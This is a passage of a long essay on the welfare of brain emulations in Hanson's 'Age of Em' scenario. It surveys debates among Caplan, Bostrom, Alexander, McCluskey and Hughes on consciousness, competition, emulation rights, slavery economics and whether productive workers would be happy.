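Caplan, appalled, wrote at Econlib (2016) that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that even an infinite population of emulations would not mitigate it. Hanson answered that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. Hanson's arithmetic is correct, since if the full scale represented the value of 100 trillion good lives, a tenth of a point would be worth a trillion of them, over a hundred times the number of people alive today.

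Hanson's ratings still imply that he would accept a large risk of extinction. Caplan had argued that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of turning on humanity, the chance over one calendar year would be about 40%, because so many generations would fit into the year. Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks employers would copy docile people. On Hanson's scale, a 40% chance of losing 0.1 points is an expected loss of 0.04 points, while the arrival of emulations adds 3.

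Those 3 points are weaker evidence about emulations' welfare than they seem. Hanson is comparing an emulation era with a future without any AI, and the advantage he mentions is a better chance that civilization will continue. Someone who thought emulations' lives were only barely worth living could give the same ratings. The ratings also don't compare Hanson's lightly regulated era with one in which emulations had more legal protection.

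Most of the disagreement about extinction comes from disagreement about consciousness. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reports that Caplan doesn't think robots can be conscious. Caplan concedes that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans makes sense if emulations are literally conscious. If they are not, they have no welfare, and adding more of them cannot make up for human extinction. Hanson calls Caplan's view a "bizarrely numerological moral theory", on which only creatures made of atoms with the right number of protons matter. Neither offers much argument about consciousness itself.

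Caplan and Hanson would probably still disagree if they settled that question. Caplan thinks the lives of conscious emulations would be "hard, if not hellish". Whether that is true depends largely on whether they could quit. He also thinks of his descendants as biological humans, while Hanson is willing to count emulations among his own. Hanson told Fitch that he would want his children to try to become emulations, much as a farmer two centuries ago might have wanted his children to succeed in the city.

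A person could accept that emulations are conscious and happy and still think that no number of them would make up for the death of every biological human, just as a parent doesn't think a new baby makes up for a child who died. Caplan suspects that Hanson would feel this way in practice, and is sure that Hanson would be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knows. On Hanson's scale, however, those deaths are subtracted from a total, so enough good lives elsewhere can outweigh them.

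## The view that competition would strip out what makes life good

Hanson's emulations are poor and busy, but they still have friends, entertainment and things they are proud of. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that such minds would last. He argued in a 2004 paper that competition might gradually favor minds that had given up most of what people value, and perhaps minds that felt nothing at all.

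Bostrom was arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution has so far produced ever more capable and conscious creatures, so we can trust it to keep going in a good direction. He thinks this record is much weaker evidence than it looks. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, the only creatures able to study their own history would live on the other 0.1%, and all of them would see a long run of success. Even if progress on Earth was inevitable, the conditions that produced it could change.

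### Desires that copying would overtake

Someone today who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity. Hardly anyone wants to do this, because human desires evolved under conditions that no longer exist. Bostrom uses the term "evolutionary disequilibrium" for this mismatch between what people want and what would now leave the most offspring. If conditions stayed fixed for long enough, selection would remove the mismatch, and groups like the Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects birth control, would make up a growing share of the population. The Hutterites averaged nine children per woman in a 1953 study he cites.

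Human generations are so long that this kind of selection hardly matters to anyone alive, but emulations could be copied much faster. Suppose one emulation in a million would happily give up all her leisure, and this lets her clan make 10% more copies than other clans in each round of copying. Emulations like her would be half the population after about 145 rounds. That would take about 3,600 years if each round lasted a human generation of 25 years, but less than five months at one round per day. Bostrom thinks some people alive today would gladly forgo leisure if it meant more copies of themselves, so no one would have to design the first such emulation.

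Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), compared this process to a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with all the raw materials it needed to replicate, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat, so strands that had lost the instructions for one copied themselves faster and took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. The experiment shows how fast selection can discard whatever a replicator has stopped needing. But Spiegelman's RNA was given its materials, while an emulation has to earn her hardware and must keep every ability her job requires, and the experiment doesn't show how much of a human mind that is.

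### Outsourcing a mind one faculty at a time

Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario begins when neuroscientists learn to isolate single faculties in an emulation, such as arithmetic or the ability to put thoughts into words, and connect them to faculties from other emulations. At first, these modules need training before they work well together. Modules that follow a common standard connect more easily and so earn more, which pushes everyone toward the standard.

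The contract lawyer can now stop doing her own accounts and rent time on a module copied from someone much better at arithmetic. Later she rents another to phrase her clauses, and eventually one that examines her goals and runs her life better than she could. Bostrom compares emulations who keep doing these things themselves to people who grow their own vegetables. Such emulations may enjoy the work, but they are less efficient, and over time they lose out to those who outsource.

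Eventually there may be only modules and networks of modules, and Bostrom thinks it possible that none of them would be conscious. Most people don't believe a corporation has feelings beyond those of its employees, or that a surgeon who removes a malfunctioning piece of someone's brain wrongs the piece. If no module or network were conscious, their society could be rich and inventive without benefiting anyone.

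It isn't clear that minds can be split into modules this easily. Bostrom admits that a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module so closely that neither would be much use elsewhere. He points to the economics of firms, where Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies do some work themselves because using the market has its own costs. By the same reasoning, the lawyer would keep any faculty that cost less to use than an outside module cost to brief and check, though nobody knows which faculties those would be.

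The comparison with corporations is also weak evidence that the result would be unconscious. Employees communicate by talking and writing, but Bostrom's modules exchange high-bandwidth signals, as parts of a brain do. Such a network might be more like a brain than a company.

### All work and no fun

Even if everyone stays conscious, most of what people enjoy for its own sake could disappear. Bostrom's list includes humor, love, games, art, sex, friendship, parenting and sport. People have a taste for these because it was useful to their ancestors, but that taste might not help an emulation get copied. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, gives the example of play, which young animals use mainly to practice skills they will need later. An emulation can start work as an adult who already has the skills. Bostrom imagines that the fittest workers might do nothing but intense, repetitive work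 to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

The workers might enjoy the work and want nothing else, so how bad this would be depends on which account of welfare is right. The outsourcing scenario is worse, because if nobody is conscious, there is no welfare on any account.

Some leisure would survive because it makes workers more productive, such as an evening with friends that improves an emulated lawyer's work the next day. But competition would tend to shorten the evening to whatever length was best for her work on contracts, and if a drug-like tweak to her software refreshed her more cheaply, it would replace her time with friends.

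### Whether play and art could survive as signals

People danced and joked long before modern life put their desires out of equilibrium, so these habits must have been useful, or at least not harmful enough to die out, under the old conditions. They may advertise qualities that are hard to observe directly. Only a healthy peacock can sustain an enormous tail, so a peahen who prefers large tails gets a healthy mate. If human wit and musical skill work similarly, emulations might keep them, and perhaps even consciousness, as reliable signs of qualities that others want to know about.

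Bostrom can't rule out that showy displays would survive competition and preserve some of what makes life good, but he gives three reasons to doubt it. Much of the display in nature helps animals attract mates, which emulations wouldn't need to do because they would reproduce by copying. They might also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities, just as lenders today check an applicant's bank statements and ignore his watch. Finally, the displays that survived might not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for prestige by destroying large amounts of their own property in public.

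The second reason is especially strong for emulations. Hanson expects engineers to understand brains poorly, so an auditor might not be able to read the lawyer's abilities from her software. But an employer can start a copy from her snapshot, give it a day of contracts and look at the results. After that, he would learn very little about her work from her sense of humor. Emulations might still joke to impress each other, but selection would preserve the habit only if impressing each other helped them get copied.

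### Whether those who value these things could keep them

An emulation with savings could presumably keep paying for music whatever her competitors did. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. The emulations who kept their hobbies might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out, or they might survive in the same numbers but become a shrinking fraction of the population. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the rivals would use space, energy and matter that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares only about people who actually come to exist might find that outcome quite acceptable.

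Bostrom also doubts that private spending would protect these ways of life for long. More productive minds might steal from the hobbyists, or persuade governments to favor their own interests. The hobbyists' descendants might lose interest in hobbies more often than other emulations took them up. And if a million people each want music to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for it. His remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which could tax outsourcing and subsidize the minds it wanted to preserve.

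### From emulations to software unlike a brain

*Superintelligence* describes another route to the same empty society, one that does not require anyone to rent modules. Investors would spend enormous sums looking for a more efficient way to run emulations, because it would help every clan, while better training for one lawyer helps only her copies. Bostrom imagines millions, billions or even trillions of copies of the best researchers working on the problem, some running far faster than biological brains. They would look for ways to get the same work from less computing and would try to build AI from scratch. He therefore expects the era of human-like emulations to be brief.

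Competition would then favor software less and less like a brain. Pleasure and pain might disappear. They motivate animals, but a worker of a different design might instead calculate which action best served its goals. In the extreme case, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children," no one would be conscious.

Emulations would fare very differently depending on whether AI replaces them or they gradually turn into it. If researchers build a cheaper AI from scratch, emulations lose their jobs, but any who can still pay for hardware remain as conscious as before. If shortcuts change the emulations themselves, each version could keep saying it felt fine because the previous version did. Employers paying for contracts would have little reason to check whether the claim was still true.

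### Alexander's empty economy

In his 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander illustrated the danger with an imaginary battery company. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families and the chief executive wants a yacht. Their work eventually lets a mother drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the workers with robots, the inventor with a search algorithm and the executive with a program, because each change increases profits. Banks that exist only to grow replace the human shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to similar companies. The economy still grows, but nobody benefits.

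Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from his interpretation of the writer Nick Land. He places this empty economy at one end of a spectrum and present-day humans at the other. Emulations with leisure fall in between, and emulations without leisure fall closer to the Ascended Economy. He expects employers to push emulations toward that end by deliberately altering their minds. He says that if employers made full use of such changes, he would see almost no interesting difference between the emulation economy and the Ascended Economy.

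He also concedes that if employers selected emulations who were really happy to work eighteen hours a day for their whole lives, it would be hard to object on utilitarian grounds. He objects anyway, on behalf of values he admits are provincial and arbitrary. Someone who doesn't share those values would need another reason to think such emulations were badly off.

In an earlier post, *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Alexander claimed that harsh competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, "necessarily" removes everything that isn't maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. This is stronger than anything Bostrom says, and probably too strong. Competition removes a trait only if the trait is a disadvantage, some competitors lack it, and they have time to take over. In the earlier example, a clan with a 10% advantage took over in less than five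 months. With a 0.1% advantage it would need about 38 years, far longer than Hanson expects the whole era to last. Even tiny disadvantages could matter over millions of years, but that is a concern more for the distant future than for the first emulations.

### McCluskey's reply

In a 2017 post on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey agreed that competition could destroy things people care about but thought most of the problem was not urgent. He used X to stand for whatever matters, such as consciousness or fun, and considered two extreme cases.

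In one case, a mind loses X in a single identifiable step. McCluskey suspects that many people who worry about this would stop worrying once giving up X became useful, just as people who fear that cameras steal souls tend to lose that fear when they find a use for cameras. He takes such inconsistency as evidence that X was not very important to them. That inference is hasty, since a smoker who can't quit may still care a lot about her health. McCluskey is more concerned about losing something like happiness, which is real but hard to measure, and which he thinks the arrival of farming or industry may have permanently reduced.

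In the other case, X consists of a million small parts, and giving up one of them doubles how much a person has of all the rest, so each trade looks worthwhile. McCluskey already lets a GPS device navigate for him and might later let an AI write his blog, and after enough of these trades it becomes hard to say how much of him is left. He concedes that incentives lead in a bad direction here. This case is very close to Bostrom's outsourcing scenario.

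The all-work scenario bothers McCluskey less. He thinks designers could make minds that enjoy work without losing much of what he values. He also expects the work to end once civilization has turned all nearby matter into the best possible computers and sent probes to settle the rest of the universe. Working would then gain nothing more, and everyone could have fun. *Superintelligence* similarly predicts that the clans that save the most will come to own nearly everything, but will live like misers until they run out of investments and start spending.

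Much depends on whether the misers would still want anything by then. McCluskey thinks that storing the instructions for valuing fun would take very few resources compared with running a mind, though he admits that even tiny resource demands can add up over enough generations. Even if he is right, the lawyer's employer may have deleted her long before any fun begins.

McCluskey also suggests that people could wait until minds without X made up perhaps 1% of the population and then suppress them. If these minds were only slightly more efficient than others, there would be plenty of time to act. Even with a 10% advantage in each daily round, they would take 48 days to grow from 1% of the population to half, and an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience those days as about 130 years.

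But the plan works only if someone can tell which minds have lost X. McCluskey says an enforcer would need to inspect almost any software and understand it well enough not to be misled. If minds lost X gradually, people would also have to agree on how much of it a mind could lose before it counted toward the 1%. His reply is therefore much more reassuring about a sudden, recognizable loss than about the slow outsourcing that Bostrom describes.

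### A possibility, not a forecast

Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe either that competition leads to these outcomes by default or that it doesn't. He only needs them to be a coherent possibility, because he wants to weaken people's confidence that unguided evolution will turn out well, and his argument succeeds at that.

This view is less effective against Hanson, who mostly describes one short era. Most emulations in that era could have lives worth living even if their successors eventually lost everything worth having. Predicting that loss would require showing that a mind that feels and plays costs more to run than one that does the same work without feeling or playing. No one has built either kind of worker, so no one can compare their costs yet.

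## The view that emulations would be an exploited workforce owed rights

Even if competition changed later generations, the first emulations would still be recognizable people working for very low pay. The bioethicist James Hughes thought governments should respond as they would to mass poverty among any other people. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia." Hanson found the passage in 2006 and complained on a mailing list that Hughes had misrepresented him, saying he had neither predicted a ruling elite nor dismissed redistribution. A journal published the argument that followed as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007).

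### Poverty as a political failure

Hughes granted that labor supply affects wages, but pointed out that taxes, minimum wages and safety laws do too. Hanson replied that any law that raised emulations' pay a lot would prevent most of them from existing. Hughes agreed, and compared this to the effect of laws that send children to school instead of to fields or factories. Parents who can't profit from their children's work have less reason to have many children, but hardly anyone thinks this is a good argument for child labor. Hughes wanted similar laws for emulations, including limits on copying and working hours.

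He could accept a smaller population because he thinks that only existing people have rights. An emulation has no right to be started, but one who is running has the same rights as anyone else. He can also use this distinction to answer an employer who says that his copies wouldn't exist if he had to pay them properly. Even if a farmer has a daughter only because he wants help on the farm, and her life is well worth living, he still has to let her go to school.

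Hanson leans against raising emulations' wages because doing so would prevent vast numbers of them from existing. He thinks that creating someone whose life is worth living is a good thing to do, though he doesn't consider this argument decisive.

### Whether emulations are owed what people are owed

Hughes's case depends on emulations being people in the sense that matters for rights. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for cases where we can't be sure: we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the brain it reproduces, and treat it accordingly. A researcher who would give a mouse a painkiller before surgery should do the equivalent for an emulated mouse. By the same reasoning, an employer should treat an emulated lawyer as he would have to treat the original lawyer.

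Sandberg also wrote, as quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves "the same cruel impulse" as pinching a real one. That is a reason not to do it even if the emulated mouse feels nothing, but it is a fairly weak basis for rights. The risk of error is a better basis, because protecting emulations that feel nothing would waste money, perhaps a great deal of it, while failing to protect emulations that do feel may mean enslaving billions of people. Caplan thinks emulations would not be conscious, but he would need to be very confident of this before ignoring the risk of enslaving them.

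However, the analogy depends on how faithfully the emulation copies the original brain. Sandberg's principle would give little support to software that had only been trained to act like a lawyer, as the simulated fly with a worm's wiring was trained to walk.

The science fiction writer David Brin, commenting on the Hanson and Hughes debate, said he might consider rights for simulations after "our myriad cyber slaves" had helped save the Earth and feed every child. If the simulations are people, this would wrong them by keeping them enslaved until we are rich and only then considering whether to stop.

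### Who should pay whom

Hughes wanted redistribution, and Hanson asked him to say from whom and to whom. Someone in this economy can be human or an emulation, rich or poor, and have few copies or many, which makes eight classes. The question is harder still because who counts as poor depends on how one measures poverty.

In the earlier example, 100,000 copies of the contract lawyer each earn $1,150 a year, $50 more than their hardware and training cost. Suppose that a human who has lost her job gets $9,000 a year from investments but needs $10,000 for food and housing.

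| What one compares | Who is poorest |
|---|---|
| Income per person | Each copy, with $1,150 |
| Income per clan | The human, because the clan earns $115 million |
| Income relative to the cost of living | The human, who is $1,000 short |
| Income per person, including people who might exist | Emulations whom nobody has started, with nothing |

Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you," regardless of how many copies someone had or what she was made of. This answer sets aside two of Hanson's three distinctions but leaves open who counts as rich. When Hanson pressed him, Hughes admitted that whether to treat a clan of copies as one very rich individual or a huge number of very poor ones was "a really serious problem." He suggested that a legislature might need two chambers, one to represent personalities and one to represent bodies.

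The puzzle is a weaker objection to Hughes's position than it seems from this exchange. Hanson leaned toward treating copies separately, because they would diverge quickly, and Hughes agreed unless the copies shared a single consciousness. Treating copies separately removes the need to compare clans. Hughes also rejects claims on behalf of people who don't exist, so he has to weigh only the copies' low incomes against the humans' higher costs.

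Hanson thought those higher costs would matter much less if humans could become emulations and chose not to. Hughes largely agreed, comparing such humans to disabled people who refuse a cure. But scanning destroys the brain, and someone who doubts she would survive it has a better reason to refuse than most patients do. A sensible version of Hughes's rule would therefore take from people who own a lot of hardware, land or shares, and give to both the emulations and the humans who couldn't support themselves.

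In 1994, Hanson proposed taxing emulations to pay the humans who would otherwise lose out. He noted that, counted per copy, this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Paying every copy would avoid that, but it would also reward people for making more copies, as Bostrom's guaranteed income example showed. Hughes's redistribution would therefore be affordable only with limits on copying.

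### Owned, indebted or free

How badly others could treat a poor emulation would depend on her legal position. In *The Future of Slavery*, a 2016 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson treated control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. A person is a slave if someone else owns all three. A debtor keeps most of the control over her actions but owes part of her income.

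For the contract lawyer, these arrangements would divide the $50 surplus as follows:

| Legal position | Who keeps the surplus | What she can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Property of an owner | The owner | Nothing |
| Free, but in debt for her own creation | The lender, until she has repaid him | A particular job, but not the payments |
| Free and without debt | She does, unless her rent rises | Any job, while she can pay for hardware |

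An owner might let emulations keep some of the money they earn. Hanson notes that slaves with complex jobs often had discretion over their work and an income of their own, and some eventually bought their freedom. But an owner can also take these privileges away.

Debt could last much longer than the size of the loan suggests. Suppose she borrows $2,500 at 5% interest to buy her computer. In the growth model described earlier, her wage falls along with the price of computers, which halves every two years. Even if she paid nothing for electricity and gave the lender her whole wage apart from the $100 for training, she would need nearly six years to clear the debt, and without the $50 surplus she would never clear it.

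Hanson suggested in 1994 that investors could lend to a whole family of copies, or refuse credit to anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted. He also expected investors to look for capable borrowers with "extreme and pliable values." An indebted emulation might therefore stay in a job she hated to protect her family's credit. She would remember agreeing to the loan, but the original who made the agreement would still have her old job and savings.

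Even a free emulation without debts could end up keeping little of what she earns. One reader at Overcoming Bias argued that the owner of her hardware could take almost all of it as rent, because her only alternative would be not to run. This would be true during a hardware shortage, or if one company owned all the suitable machines. If she could move to another provider, competition would keep the rent near the cost of the computer.

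At subsistence wages, these three emulations might have almost the same amount of money. The free worker's main advantage is that she can leave an employer who mistreats her. The debtor can also leave if another employer will let her keep up her payments.

### Whether slavery would pay

Hanson doubts that slavery would be profitable at subsistence wages because, he told Gizmodo, it was higher wages that attracted slavers in the past. The economist Evsey Domar made the general argument in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), published in 1970 as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*.

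Domar started with Russia in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when the state supported its soldiers by giving them land. There was plenty of land but not enough people to work it, and peasants kept leaving for newly conquered territory. Landowners had to compete for workers, which left them little income. The government gradually restricted the peasants' right to move, and by the mid-seventeenth century they were serfs. A landowner could then take most of what his peasants produced beyond what they needed to live. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work cannot all exist together, although any two can.

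If the population grows until a worker produces only enough to live on, a free worker costs hardly more than a slave. Landowners can then live on rent without forcing anyone to work, and former slaves, in Domar's words, "become free provided they stay poor." In an emulation economy, hardware takes the place of land, and copying can end a shortage of workers very quickly.

Domar also gave a test for when an owner would keep his slaves:

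*W*<sub>f</sub> − *W*<sub>s</sub> > *P*<sub>f</sub> − *P*<sub>s</sub>

*W*<sub>f</sub> is a free worker's wage, *W*<sub>s</sub> is the cost of keeping a slave, including supervision, and *P*<sub>f</sub> and *P*<sub>s</sub> are what each produces. Ignoring supervision, the contract lawyer's owner saves $50 a year by keeping her as a slave. If she would produce 5% more as a free worker, worth about $57, he would do better by freeing her. In a comment on McCluskey's review of his book, Hanson apparently guessed that emulations would typically earn about 10% above subsistence. The saving would then be about $110, and she would have to produce around 9% more as a free worker for her owner to gain by freeing her.

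The test also shows that Hanson's claim is incomplete. If fear makes a slave produce more than a free worker, the right side is negative, and slavery can be profitable even when there are no wages to save. Hanson thinks fear probably had this effect on plantations but probably wouldn't in most emulations' jobs. Supervision might still cost more than the extra output is worth, but another reader at Overcoming Bias pointed out that an owner could terrorize one emulation and then copy her, spreading the cost across the copies, as with training.

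Hanson offered two possible reasons why slaveholders in the American South didn't turn their slaves into debtors: credit markets may have failed, or, more plausibly, full control may have been especially productive on plantations. The economic historian Bradley Hansen objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that credit markets for buying slaves were well developed. Hanson apparently replied that well-developed markets can still fail. If Hansen is right, the second explanation becomes more likely, and Hanson's preference for debt over slavery depends even more on emulations' work being unlike plantation work.

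Hansen also corrected Hanson's claim that slaves were about 10% of the population of the South. The true share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina, so slavery could supply much more of a region's labor than Hanson implied.

The historical evidence for Domar's argument is mixed. The Black Death made labor scarce in England, but serfdom did not return, and Domar had to use politics to explain why. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, some historians think scarcity helped end serfdom, because peasants could leave for vacant farms or for workshops in towns. But in *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie used data from 1757 on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia and found that, overall, landlords used more coercion where there was more land per worker. The economic motive seems real, but whether landlords could act on it depended on what governments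 allowed.

Low wages also couldn't protect emulations until wages had fallen. While contract lawyers still earned $100,000 a year and an emulation cost $1,000 a year to run, owning one could bring in $99,000 a year. Governments would be deciding whether emulations were people just when owning them was most profitable. On his blog Bet On It, Caplan predicted that neither most people nor the law would see emulations as human, and that their creators would choose whom to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Hanson expects the earliest emulations to be well-paid volunteers in a world that already forbids slavery, which would make enslaving them harder. But Domar noted that serfdom could long outlast the labor shortage that had caused it, and slavery that began in those early years might outlast high wages too.

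### Stolen copies

A ban on slavery would not protect an emulation whose snapshot had been stolen. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who obtained one copy might torture millions of duplicates into working for them in secret. The torture would leave no physical evidence, and the original might never find out. He thought emulations might keep their brains in physical bodies, with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in, and avoid traveling as data without strong encryption.

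Domar's argument is less reassuring here, because a thief avoids paying for training as well as wages. He would save $150 a year on each stolen copy of the contract lawyer. A hundred copies would save him only $15,000, and a million would need $1 billion of hardware a year, which would be hard to hide. A specialist would be a better target. If training costs were $10,000 a year per copy, as in the smallest trade in the earlier table, a hundred stolen copies would save about $1 million. Thieves might also want a copy for reasons unrelated to wages. Hanson told Gizmodo that they could torture one for her secrets, and that even a credible threat to do so would give them power over the original.

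How common this would be depends mostly on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favored publishing emulation technology openly. They argued that openness would make the technology safer if the computers running emulations could be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they couldn't. Giulio Prisco, another commentator on the Hanson and Hughes debate, expected emulations to rely on something like the copy protection now used on films and music, and expected people to break it.

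### Slaves who agree, or whose owners are kind

Hanson told Gizmodo that a few emulations would be "open source," letting anyone copy them for any task without having to steal them. Bostrom, as summarized in *Superintelligence 18*, thought that artificial minds might live much like slaves without legally being slaves, and might be selected for liking it. In the discussion, someone who appears to be Hanson dismissed the idea of selecting workers who would give everything to their employer, arguing that workers near subsistence have little to give. Another participant replied that an emulation who couldn't afford hardware might still let an employer alter her mind in return for little more than a promise not to leave her in abject pain.

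John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future freedom. The objection is stronger for emulations, because one emulation's agreement may bind its copies. An open source emulation can agree once and carry on with her life, while a thousand copies who remember agreeing can't leave.

Suppose that the contract lawyer's owner pays her well, gives her evenings off and would never hurt her. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere in her life whenever he liked, a condition Pettit calls domination. She depends on his staying kind, so she has reason to flatter him and keep her complaints to herself. An emulation's owner would have even more power than a human slave's master, since he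 could pause, copy or edit her without her noticing.

If the owner never used this power and she never worried about it, a hedonist would say her life was as good as a free worker's. Someone who thinks control over one's own life is good in itself would say it was worse. But on Pettit's view, she could be wronged whatever her welfare, so evidence that emulations enjoyed their lives would not be enough to answer Hughes.

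Domination can also occur without slavery. A landlord who can switch off a free emulation at an hour's notice has much the same power over her as an owner, unless she can easily move to another landlord or the law limits what he can do. The former slaves in Domar's account, free but poor and working on someone else's land, could be in a similar position.

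## Whether the most productive emulation would be a happy one

An emulation's pay and legal position may reveal little about how she feels while she works. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against imagining ourselves in her place. Most of us would be miserable if we worked constantly and never saw our families again, but someone with access to an emulation's software could reset her mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery.

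Bostrom assumes an unregulated market in which investors choose emulations' moods to maximize profit. They would pick whichever mood made an emulation's work most valuable, so emulations' happiness would depend on which mood is most productive in each job.

Competition could favor productive moods over comfortable ones even if no investor were cruel or owned an emulation. If a free clan chose its members' moods for comfort, a rival clan that chose them for output could charge clients less. But this argument assumes that moods are easy to adjust without damaging the worker, and Hanson expected engineers to find only a few useful changes to brains.

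### Eager workers and anxious ones

Human happiness is a reason for optimism. Bostrom cites surveys in which people around the world rated their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies of how often people feel good and bad emotions similarly found an average balance of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If people have been at least moderately happy in most times, places and occupations, moderate happiness was probably useful to them, and it might also be useful to minds descended from theirs.

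Bostrom thinks this inference is weak, because a mood that helped hunter-gatherers might not help an edited emulation working in a virtual office. His figures also cover people's whole lives, including time off work, which an emulation might have very little of.

He also suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved partly as a signal. A cheerful person seems healthy, well liked and confident about the future, which makes others want her company. If so, people may be happier than their work requires. An investor who cared only about the work would then have a reason to make emulations less happy, unless colleagues or clients still responded to their cheerfulness.

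In Bostrom's hopeful case, the best state of mind for most jobs is "joyful eagerness." Emulations would be comfortable and love their work, and he says the era could be "quite paradisiacal." In his grim case, happy workers waste effort. They may be more inclined to creative leaps that most employers don't want, while a sullen or anxious worker concentrates on finishing the job without mistakes. He imagines someone running up a steep treadmill who won't get another break until she dies in 49 years.

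Bostrom claims only that nobody knows the grim case to be false, not that it is likely. Because it would be so bad, he wants a way to intervene if the era goes wrong, and perhaps an "escape hatch" that would let emulations die if their lives became permanently worse than not existing. But that would help only emulations who still wanted to use it. An owner who can set a worker's mood may also be able to remove her wish to leave without making her work any less unpleasant.

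### Happiness and output

Experiments on ordinary people mostly support the hopeful view that the most productive emulation would be happy. In *Happiness and Productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015) made a randomly chosen group of people happier before a task that paid by the amount completed. Across three styles of experiment, the happier group produced about 12% more. A fourth study, of people who had recently suffered a bereavement or an illness in the family, found that lower happiness went with lower productivity. This is weaker evidence about mood, because a bereaved person may also be short of sleep or busy with practical problems.

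If happy workers had a lasting 12% advantage in a competitive emulation economy, their clans could take over within months, like the clan that gave up its leisure in the earlier example. Anxiety would spread just as quickly if anxious workers had the advantage.

Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, followed about 1,800 sales workers at 11 call centers of the British telephone company BT for six months. Every Thursday, the workers received an email survey and clicked one of five faces to show how happy they had felt that week. The researchers matched the answers with company records of calls and sales.

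A worker might be happy because she has sold a lot, so a correlation between happiness and sales wouldn't show which caused the other. The researchers used the weather to separate the two. Bad weather near a call center made its workers less happy, but the company routed calls from across the country to whichever center had someone free, so most callers were somewhere else. If local weather affected sales only through workers' moods, then the drop in sales during a gloomy week measures the effect of their lower mood.

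Bellet and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in happiness, about one face on the scale, raised a worker's weekly sales by 18% to 24%, or four to six sales. In the final version of the study, which took into account how much of the weather workers could see from inside the building, they attributed most of the effect to workers turning more of their calls into sales. Happier workers also made somewhat more calls per hour and kept more closely to their schedules, but they did not take fewer breaks or come to work more often.

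The effect was larger when workers were persuading customers to upgrade or renew than when they were taking routine orders. This fits the idea that cheerfulness works partly by making other people respond well. If so, it would help less for an emulation who checks contracts alone. Even in sales, a customer hears only the worker's voice, so if an emulation could sound cheerful without feeling it, her employer would have no reason to care whether she felt it.

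Non-response also weakens the study by Bellet and colleagues. The World Database of Happiness records a non-response rate of 63%, and workers who ignore a weekly email about their feelings may differ from those who answer it.

### Low moods and careful work

Bostrom's grim case depends more on mistakes than on speed, and some psychologists think people pay closer attention when they are in a low mood. In a 2009 study, Joseph Forgas and two colleagues questioned shoppers who had just left a small store in Sydney. When the weather was bad, shoppers remembered more of the unusual objects the researchers had put on display than shoppers did on sunny days. One explanation is that people take a low mood as a warning that something is wrong and examine their surroundings more carefully, while they take a good mood as a sign that they can rely on habit.

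Bad weather was associated with fewer sales in Britain and better memory in Sydney. Both results could easily be right, since selling a broadband contract and noticing an odd object on a counter are different tasks. But remembering a few trinkets for a few minutes is very different from drafting contracts for years, and people who are unhappy for a long time often find it hard to concentrate.

There is also conflicting evidence from call centers. Coviello and colleagues (2018), whose paper Bellet and colleagues discuss, studied American workers who mostly did not sell anything, and found that they handled calls more slowly when they were in a better mood. They may have been chatting, or solving customers' problems properly. An employer who paid for emulations by the call would care which it was, but might choose the less cheerful worker in either case.

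A contract lawyer has to persuade the other side to accept clauses and notice when clauses contradict each other. If different moods suited these two tasks, an employer could use a cheerful copy of the lawyer to negotiate and an anxious copy to proofread. The number of happy emulations would then depend on how much of each task the economy needed.

### Pain and reward under slavery

Slaveholders used rewards as well as fear to make enslaved people work. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Fenoaltea (1984) argued that the choice depended on whether a task required effort or care. Pain works for tasks that mainly require effort, such as carrying ore, because an overseer can easily see whether someone is working hard. Frightened people are worse at tasks that require care, and they may deliberately damage valuable equipment, so for these tasks owners relied more on rewards,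 including the chance to become free.

The mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, fit this pattern. According to research Fenoaltea cites, the forced laborers there carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. Turpentine farms in the American South were at the other extreme. Employers there kept using pain after slavery was abolished, longer than anyone else except prisons.

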